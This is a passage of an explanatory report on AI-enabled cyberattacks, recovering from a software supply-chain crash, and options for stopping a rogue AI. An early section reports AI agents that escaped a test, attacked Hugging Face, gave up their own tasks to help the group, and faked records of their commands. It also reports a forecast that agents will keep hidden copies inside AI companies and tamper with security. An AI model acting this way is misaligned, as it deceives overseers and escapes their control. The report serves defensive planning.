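Self-interest also doesn't prevent accidents. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in the code made it copy itself far too often, and within hours it had disabled about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network, according to FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Morris briefly considered sending a second worm to stop the first. The criminals in the worked scenario would face a similar problem by the end of day 1, with hundreds of agents still following an instruction to steal cryptocurrency.

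### The argument over the Hugging Face attack

People who have studied the same attack disagree about what it means for the future. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in August that the attack was far more severe than she had expected. She felt it was more than halfway from the cheating that AI models were known for six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She pointed to the number of agents, their willingness to give up their own tasks to help the group, and their attempts to fake records of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

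Cotra expects that within about six months of the attack, the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could interfere with the company's security systems and recruit newer models as they arrived. She later clarified that she expects only this first step within six months, not a takeover. Even that step would matter for trust in software, because banks and hospitals would be using models from a company that couldn't guarantee its own computers were secure.

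The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours is similarly worried. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, it says loss of control over powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, though it acknowledges that the incidents so far have done no significant damage.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack. She says that talking about machines as if they had intentions lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful.

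Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a broader sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained tools. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. In September, they described their reading of the recent incidents as a middle ground between the views of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

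Khlaaf is largely right about the cause. Hundreds of agents shared a credential, the monitors were off and staff dismissed an early alert. But if a leading company can neglect basic security, others will too, so her explanation doesn't make a repeat unlikely. It also gives little reassurance about a group that releases agents on purpose. According to FAI, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, finds that prospect more troubling than the attack itself because such a group would give its agents many advantages that OpenAI's agents lacked.

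Cotra's "more than halfway" is a personal judgement that nobody can measure, and much of her argument concerns events inside AI companies. A crash requires much less than a takeover. Someone could agree fully with the sceptics that AI is an ordinary tool and still expect criminals to do great harm with it, as they have with other software.

### Putting numbers on it

Forecasts about AI and cyberattacks have mostly been low. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether people would widely blame such a disaster on an AI cyberattack before 2025. The users gave it a 1% chance. The RAND Forecasting Initiative later collected a forecast of 4% for a significant AI-enabled attack by a state on a G20 country's infrastructure before July 2026. Both questions resolved as "no", which is weak evidence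 that the forecasters were right, because an event with a 20% chance also fails to happen four times out of five.

The most relevant forecasts are about worms. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). They asked about "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, take full control of a machine and need no mistake by its user. North Korea and Russia could use such exploits in the 2017 worms only because someone had leaked them from the NSA.

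The survey asked for the chance that at least one data-destroying worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. It then asked how the answer would change if an open-weight model without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits within three months.

| | Without further AI progress | If AI made elite exploits widely available |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | about 12% | 41% |
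| Median superforecaster | about 5% | 15% |

The left-hand column has some historical support. Two worms each caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, or about one every eight years, though only NotPetya came near $10 billion.

The survey was small, with 17 to 21 people in each round, and Halstead and Righetti treat the results as rough guides to scale. The median superforecaster didn't expect AI to reach this level until about 2029, and the median expert expected it about two years later. Claude Mythos Preview appeared after the survey, in April 2026. Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative and can't rule out that an open-weight model of the same standard would be enough.

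The best-known estimates of the cost of a bad week come from Lloyd's. In 2019 it modelled a worm that spreads by email, encrypts files and hits 250,000 to 613,000 companies. It estimated a total loss of $85 billion to $193 billion, at most about 0.2% of a year's world output. Halstead and Righetti reach a similar figure, around $100 billion, for worst-case versions of the 2017 worms. Insurers would cover only part of such a loss, since the world's cyber insurance premiums total about $15 billion a year.

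### A severe week and a lasting collapse

A severe week and a lasting collapse have very different odds. In a severe week, people in many countries can't safely install updates or log in to important services for several days before things start to improve. In a lasting collapse, they still can't three months later.

The worm survey gives a starting point for estimating the chance of the severe week. If there is an even chance that a good enough open-weight model arrives early in 2027, the experts' two figures average to about a 26% chance of a $10 billion worm that year, and the superforecasters' to 10%. Many such worms wouldn't cause general distrust. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, and most people outside Ukraine never had to think about it. If one such worm in three made people doubt their software in general, the chance would be 3% to 9%. Forged signatures or a hijacked security update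 could have the same effect without a worm, which raises the estimate a little. A reasonable guess for 2027 is 5% to 10%, but it could easily be three times too high or too low.

A lasting collapse would require attackers to keep undoing the repairs. Suppose engineers clean 30% of the compromised machines each week, and attackers retake 10% of the clean ones. The compromised share settles at 25%, where engineers clean as many machines each week as attackers retake (7.5% of the total). If attackers retake only 1% of the clean machines each week, the share settles at about 3%. To keep the share high, attackers would have to keep finding new ways in for months, while governments and large companies looked for them and owners disconnected whatever they could do without.

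Forecasters consider damage on that scale very unlikely. In the same survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave about a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026, assuming no further AI progress. If widely available exploits tripled that chance, as they roughly did for the smaller attacks, it would be about 0.3%. FutureSearch gives a 1% chance that several countries will deliberately disconnect from the internet over AI by January 2028, and thinks that would take a sudden jump in AI's abilities and a panicked response.

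A long power cut would make any recovery much harder, but attacks on electricity grids have so far been small. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack that left about 100 million Americans without power for a week would be some 10,000 times more disruptive than any on record.

The chance of a lasting collapse in any one year is therefore probably well below 1%. This estimate is less certain than the one for a severe week, because it depends on whether AI helps attackers more than the people doing the repairs, and the forecasters were asked to assume that AI would not advance.

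## Stopping the spread and rebuilding trust

Keeping a severe week from becoming a lasting collapse takes seven steps, roughly in the order below. No single organisation has the power to carry out all of them.

| Step | Who can do it | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Security companies, maintainers or anyone who sees something odd | Little, unless it is a false alarm |
| Isolate infected machines | Whoever runs them; cloud and internet providers can also cut off customers | Everything people do with those machines |
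| Cancel stolen credentials | Their owners, or the platform that issued them | Automatic releases and logins that rely on them |
| Freeze publishing | The package registry or the host of the source repositories | Security patches as well as hostile updates |
| Find a known-good copy | Anyone who kept one | Any work newer than the copy |
| Rebuild | Each owner's technical staff, or the maker of a locked device | Days or weeks of normal work |
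| Reconnect | Each owner, together with suppliers and customers | Possibly everything again, if one infected machine remains |

Even investigating an attack can be dangerous. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, points out that people studying ChainDrop could infect their own computers by opening the infected project's folder in some code editors.

### Worms that delete files when someone cancels a credential

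The Tensorlake worm was one of several in 2026 that attackers designed to punish victims for cancelling a stolen credential. These worms left a small program on the victim's computer that tried the stolen GitHub credential once a minute. If GitHub rejected the credential, the program ran a command the attackers had chosen.

In the worm that spread through TanStack's packages in May, that command deleted everything in the user's home folder, according to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*. Akamai describes the same behaviour, and Cross reports that the Tensorlake version could do this on Windows as well as Linux. ChainDrop's attackers could change the command remotely, so Marinho couldn't say whether cancelling a credential would delete files, infect the machine again or do nothing.

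Marinho recommends a different order:

1. Disconnect the computer from the network but leave it switched on. The trap reacts to a rejection from GitHub, and a disconnected computer gets no answer at all.
2. Copy the evidence, because the trap erases itself after about a day.
3. Remove the worm and the trap.
4. Cancel the credentials, starting with the one for npm, which the worm uses to spread.
5. Look for anything the thief did with them.

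Any machine that definitely ran the worm needs a complete rebuild, since nobody has a full list of what the worm might have changed.

However, the thief can keep using the stolen credential while the victim cleans the laptop. That is probably an acceptable risk for one programmer with valuable files and no backup. GitHub faces a harder choice. Cancelling thousands of stolen credentials at once would stop all the thieves, but it might wipe every infected computer that was still online. npm's mass cancellation in May probably avoided this because the traps checked GitHub credentials and npm cancelled its own. GitHub might also be able to make suspect credentials read-only. They would still pass the trap's check, and the thief could still read private code but couldn't change or publish anything.

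Infinum, a software company, began its response in May by telling all its engineers on Slack not to cancel anything or stop any suspicious program. It then scanned every computer from a central system and found no infections. The advice was good, but in a crash, engineers would have to decide whether such a message was real, since a thief would also want them to leave stolen credentials active.

### Freezing publication without stopping repairs

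When the first Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025, GitHub removed more than 500 packages from npm and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Such blocking works well as long as the worm's copies resemble each other. If they don't, a registry may have to stop all new releases, including patches that people need.

Partial freezes do less harm. Arch Linux, a version of Linux that relies heavily on volunteers, stopped letting people take over abandoned packages during a wave of hijackings, according to iTnews' *Arch Linux halts package adoptions after malware hijacking wave*. Maintainers who already had packages could presumably keep updating them. PyPI now permanently rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, which stops an attacker from adding malicious files to a version that people have trusted for years. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new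 security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) notes that no such attack on PyPI has been confirmed, so the rule is preventive.

GitHub and npm made several other changes in 2026:

- Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies automatically, now waits three days by default before it proposes a new version.
- npm 12, released on 8 July, no longer runs install scripts unless the project has approved them, according to Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*.
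- A stolen npm credential that skips the second login step can no longer add maintainers or create more credentials, as GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains. GitHub also plans to stop such credentials from publishing directly.
- Companies can use a new filter to block packages that are too recent, run install scripts or appear in malware warnings, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026).

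These changes help only if people adopt them. ChainDrop relied on install scripts and still reached hundreds of packages four weeks after npm 12 came out, so plenty of people must have been using older versions or have approved the scripts.

### Choosing a copy from before the attack

A backup is known to be good only if it was made before the attackers got in. A company that keeps each daily backup for two weeks has no such backup left if the attackers got in 20 days ago.

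Suppose a company has 30 daily backups and a reliable test for the infection. It can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change from clean to infected, and so on. Five tests are enough to find the last clean copy, since 2⁵ is 32. Getting a reliable test is harder. If nobody knows what the intruder changed, the company has to restore a backup that seems early enough and lose all the work done since.

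Restoring data is also not enough if the programs that handle it are suspect. The company can download those programs again, but it has to trust whoever built them. It could instead build them from source code that people have read, but it would still have to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into the instructions a processor runs.

### A backdoor that appears in no source code

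Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 why that trust is a problem. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes an attack in three stages.

In the first, Thompson changes the source code of a compiler so that whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account. The login program's source code doesn't change, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the trick.

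Compilers are programs too, and people normally build each new version with the previous one. So in the second stage, Thompson adds another trick, which makes the compiler insert both tricks into the result whenever it translates a compiler.

Finally, he builds the compiler once and then deletes both tricks from its source code. Anyone can now read the source of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. But to build a new compiler from this clean code, they have to use the old one, which puts the tricks back. The backdoor can survive as long as people build each new version of the compiler with an earlier one.

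In 2009, security researchers found Induc, a virus that altered part of the Delphi programming system on programmers' computers. Every program those programmers then built with Delphi carried the virus, including programs from honest companies whose source code was clean.

### Rebuilding a program to check it

The simplest way to detect tampering is for several people to build the same program separately and compare the results. If the publisher's build system secretly added code, as in the SolarWinds attack, the publisher's file will differ from everyone else's.

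This requires the same source code to produce an identical file every time. It normally doesn't, because build tools often record details such as the time or the name of a folder. Programmers have spent more than a decade removing such differences from Debian, a free version of Linux on which many others are based. According to Reproducible Builds, the project behind much of this work, 36,485 packages (95.4%) in the coming Debian version for ordinary PCs now build identically. Another 1,256 (3.3%) still differ, usually for harmless reasons, and most of the rest fail to build.

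Since 9 May 2026, Debian has kept packages that fail this check out of its testing branch, where it prepares its next release, as Rudra reports in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (2026). A related service, described in Levsen's *reproduce.debian.net* (2026), rebuilds the packages Debian actually distributes. Checking those packages matters more to users, because two test builds could match while the download contained something else.

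Identical rebuilding doesn't catch Thompson's backdoor, since everyone who uses the same bad compiler gets the same bad file. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a way to catch it with a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. Use the second compiler to build the suspect compiler's source code. Call the result B. Its instructions differ from the suspect's, because compilers translate in different ways, but it should behave the same.
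2. Use B to build the same source code again. Call this result C.
3. Compare C with the suspect compiler's own file.

If the suspect hasn't been tampered with and was originally used to compile itself from that source, C will match it exactly. This is because B and the suspect were built from the same source code, so they turn the same input into the same output. If the suspect contains Thompson's tricks, C won't have them and the two files will differ. The check fails only if the second compiler contains matching tricks, so an attacker would have had to corrupt two unrelated products.

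A third approach avoids old compilers almost entirely. In 2023, the makers of Guix, another free operating system, showed how to build its software from a starting program of 357 bytes, about as long as a short paragraph. A person can check every byte. The program only turns typed digits into machine instructions, but that is enough to build a slightly better tool, which builds a better one, and so on up to a modern compiler. The first steps still have to run on an existing operating system and processor, either of which could alter the result.

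All these methods show that a program matches its source code, but not that the source code is harmless. The xz backdoor came from an authorised maintainer, so independent builders starting from the same release files could all have produced the same backdoored program. Outsiders also can't rebuild commercial software whose source is secret. AI models are even harder to check, because rebuilding one means repeating its training, which is very expensive and seldom produces an identical model.

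### Maersk's ten days

In an emergency, most of this careful checking would have to wait, because companies would first need working computers. The shipping company Maersk faced this in June 2017, when the NotPetya worm got in through a hijacked update for an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. Within hours, the worm had made most of Maersk's computers useless. According to Andy Greenberg in Wired, 17 of the company's 76 port terminals stopped operating, and lorries queued outside.

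Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but it couldn't find a copy of its directory, the system that records who may log in and what each person may use. About 150 machines around the world held the directory and synced with each other. If one failed, another could take over, but nobody had planned for all of them to fail at once.

NotPetya wiped all of Maersk's domain controllers except one in Ghana, which a power cut had knocked offline before the attack. The connection there was too slow to send the data to the recovery centre in England, and none of the local staff had a British visa, so one of them flew to Nigeria and handed a hard drive to a colleague, who carried it to London.

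Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Staff took bookings by hand during that time, and Snabe said shipping volumes fell by only 20%. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Some recovery staff worked for nearly two months, so the ten-day figure covers only the core of the network.

Nobody had kept an offline copy of the directory, because each of the 150 copies seemed to be a backup of the others. They protected well against fires, floods and broken machines, but not against something that could reach them all through the same network.

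### When the helpers need help

Maersk could recover this quickly because most of the world was unaffected. Its staff bought new laptops in local shops and used WhatsApp on their own phones. They could trust Microsoft's copies of Windows. The consulting firm Deloitte had up to 200 people at the recovery centre at any one time, alongside as many as 400 from Maersk.

If 500 companies of that size needed the same help in the same week, they would need 100,000 consultants in total. The consultants would have to clean their own laptops first, or they might carry the infection from one client to the next. Shops would run out of computers, and buyers couldn't be sure new ones were clean, because factories install software from the same suppliers as everyone else.

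Two suppliers may also each need the other to recover first. In a crash, GitHub might need a clean package from npm to repair its systems, while npm might need GitHub working before it could publish one. Facebook had a similar problem within its own systems in October 2021, when a mistake disconnected its data centres from the internet for about six hours. The failure also disabled many of the tools that engineers normally used to fix such problems, and some staff had trouble getting into buildings because their door passes depended on the same network.

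Some organizations therefore have to recover before others, and a sensible order would start with electricity and phone networks, then operating system makers, then repositories and registries, then the security firms that everyone else wants to hire. The order would also have to include replacing any signing keys that attackers can forge, which depends on the move to new encryption. No authority can impose such an order on companies in different countries, and a hospital could reasonably object to waiting behind a software company.

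Reconnecting machines also takes patience. Suppose a company has cleaned 5,000 machines and each has a 0.1% chance of still being infected. The chance that at least one is infected is 99% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). If the company reconnects them all at once, any infected machine can reach all the others. If it reconnects them in 50 separate groups of 100 and watches each group for a few days, the infection will probably show up in about five groups and can't yet spread to the rest.

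### What officials asked for in RAND's exercises

RAND, a US research organisation, has tried to find out how a government would handle something like this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each, 11 to 14 people played the president's top security advisers for two hours. They first learned that a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

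The participants struggled most to decide whom they were responding to. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise to prevent a move against Taiwan, but if the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks before the AI spread. They couldn't do both, so some looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

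In every run, participants wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could shut them down. They also wanted clean backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing. One group noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and internet networks it planned to use to coordinate the response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree. Some participants wanted citizens to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

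These exercises are better evidence about gaps in planning than about what would work. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and only seven were current or former top officials, and the scenario assumed an AI far more capable and hostile than a crash requires. But choosing a response before knowing who was responsible would be much the same problem if the culprits were criminals. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, longer than the whole period the exercise covered.

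### Why nobody can simply switch off the internet

An AI is easiest to stop at the company that runs it. Even there, a strong system runs on many computers at once, so there is no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI wants to be able to shut down its agents automatically in severe cases, but that wouldn't help against an open-weight model running on stolen machines.

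Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do as a last resort if such an AI threatened people everywhere. One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. It would take roughly 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse, and ordinary buildings might still protect many computers. The explosions might also destroy the power grid, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack.

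Shutting down the internet sounds milder. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

| Method | Why it is hard | Why it might not stop an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large network companies stop telling each other where to send traffic | Nearly all of them would have to act together, and most are probably outside the United States | It might find routes through smaller or private networks |
| The 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's address directory switch it off | Nine are in the United States, but the directory has nearly 2,000 copies worldwide | Stored copies would work for about a day, and software can use numerical addresses without the directory |
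| People unplug the exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables | Satellites and private cables would remain |

Cutting off the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would still disrupt most traffic, which might slow a worm considerably. But none of these methods removes the AI from the machines it has already infected, so people would have to find and clean those machines without the internet or an easy way to send each other patches or warnings.

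Cutting off one country from the internet is much easier. In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered its few internet providers to disconnect, and almost the whole country was offline for five days. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, and Egypt depended on the internet far less than most countries do now.

A rough calculation shows that a global shutdown could cost more than the attack within days. The world produces about $300 billion of goods and services a day. If a shutdown stopped a fifth of that, which is only a guess, it would cost $60 billion a day. The total would pass $193 billion, the higher of Lloyd's estimates for a severe worm, on the fourth day. A shutdown might make sense against a threat to human survival, but it would be a very poor response to criminals stealing cryptocurrency.

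Vermeer's last option is to release AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. These programs barely exist even as designs, and they would have to spread through other people's computers much like a worm. Owners who found one on their machines could not easily tell whether it was working against the rogue AI or for it.

### Defences that don't require outsmarting the AI

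Because the last resorts look so bad, some researchers want to prepare the world to need them less. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that people don't have to outthink a very intelligent system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. The paper suggests, for example, that power stations could keep a manual shutdown control that no software can override. Robots could also have a hardware check that stops them from working unless they regularly receive signed permission from a system under human control.

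The physical example now seems stronger than the mathematical one, because a signed permission is only as secure as the signature method, and AI has begun to find weaknesses in such methods. A hand-operated switch doesn't rely on signatures, though an AI could still try to trick the person who guards it.

Gruetzemacher also separates two kinds of emergency. In the first, AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, but without hostile intent. An automatic cut-off can stop them so that people can reset them later, much as stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast. In the second, an AI actively resists. People then need to increase the pressure step by step and keep each measure in place until they are sure the threat is gone, because hidden copies could otherwise restart as soon as the networks come back. The paper sensibly advises taking a drastic step only when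 the incident is likely to do about as much damage as the step itself.

Preparing for a shutdown also makes it a more practical option. A government with stores of food and medicine is better able to disconnect a network for a week, and less likely to hesitate until it is too late. Such defences also work against more than one danger. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if society could stop an AI at the moment it tries to do harm, it wouldn't matter whether the AI had escaped or was working for criminals. Even open-weight models would be much less worrying. This would be difficult, though, because somebody would have to secure an enormous number of old systems.

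### What to prepare first

The most useful preparations are mostly cheap. The table ranks them by how much protection they seem to offer for the money, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Who | First: cheap and very useful | Next | Expensive, but worth planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registries | Make safe settings the default, such as a waiting period for new versions and no install scripts | Practise partial freezes that still let urgent patches through | Have independent builders reproduce popular packages before release |
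| Companies | Keep offline copies of the directory, build tools and important data, and practise restoring them | Wait a few days before using new package versions; print a list of emergency contacts | Arrange a second supplier for the most important systems |
| Governments | Agree in advance how to reach the main software, cloud and phone companies if normal networks are suspect | Work out which systems to disconnect first and what would happen if they did | Hand-operated shutdown controls, and stores of food and medicine |
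| Households | Agree on a way to verify a caller; leave automatic updates on | Copy important files to a drive and unplug it; keep some cash at home | Replace routers and television boxes that no longer get updates |

**Waiting before using new versions** has almost no downside. Infinum reports that people caught and withdrew most of the bad packages in the May attack within 12 to 36 hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided many of them and a three-day wait nearly all. Companies need an exception for urgent security patches. Attackers will try to exploit this by calling a hostile update urgent, so companies should confirm the urgency with a second source, such as a national cyber agency's website, before skipping the wait.

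**Offline copies** of important data are the cheapest way to prepare for a catastrophic failure. Maersk's directory, for example, fitted on a hard drive that one person could carry onto a plane. The copy has to stay unplugged, because a worm can reach anything connected, and someone has to test restoring it occasionally. Companies with thousands of machines also need a way to reinstall them automatically, because many had to repair each affected machine by hand after the CrowdStrike outage.

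**Verifying a caller** matters because AI can now imitate a voice from a short recording. The simplest method is to hang up and call back on a number that you wrote down earlier, not one that the caller gives you. A family can also agree on a secret word, though it stops being secret once someone says it to an impostor. It is safer to ask about something that never appeared online, and to ask a different question each time. Companies can keep a printed list of colleagues' numbers for calling back, and can require two people to approve any unusual payment or software change. Testing your own boss this way will feel silly, so it helps to agree beforehand that nobody will take offence.
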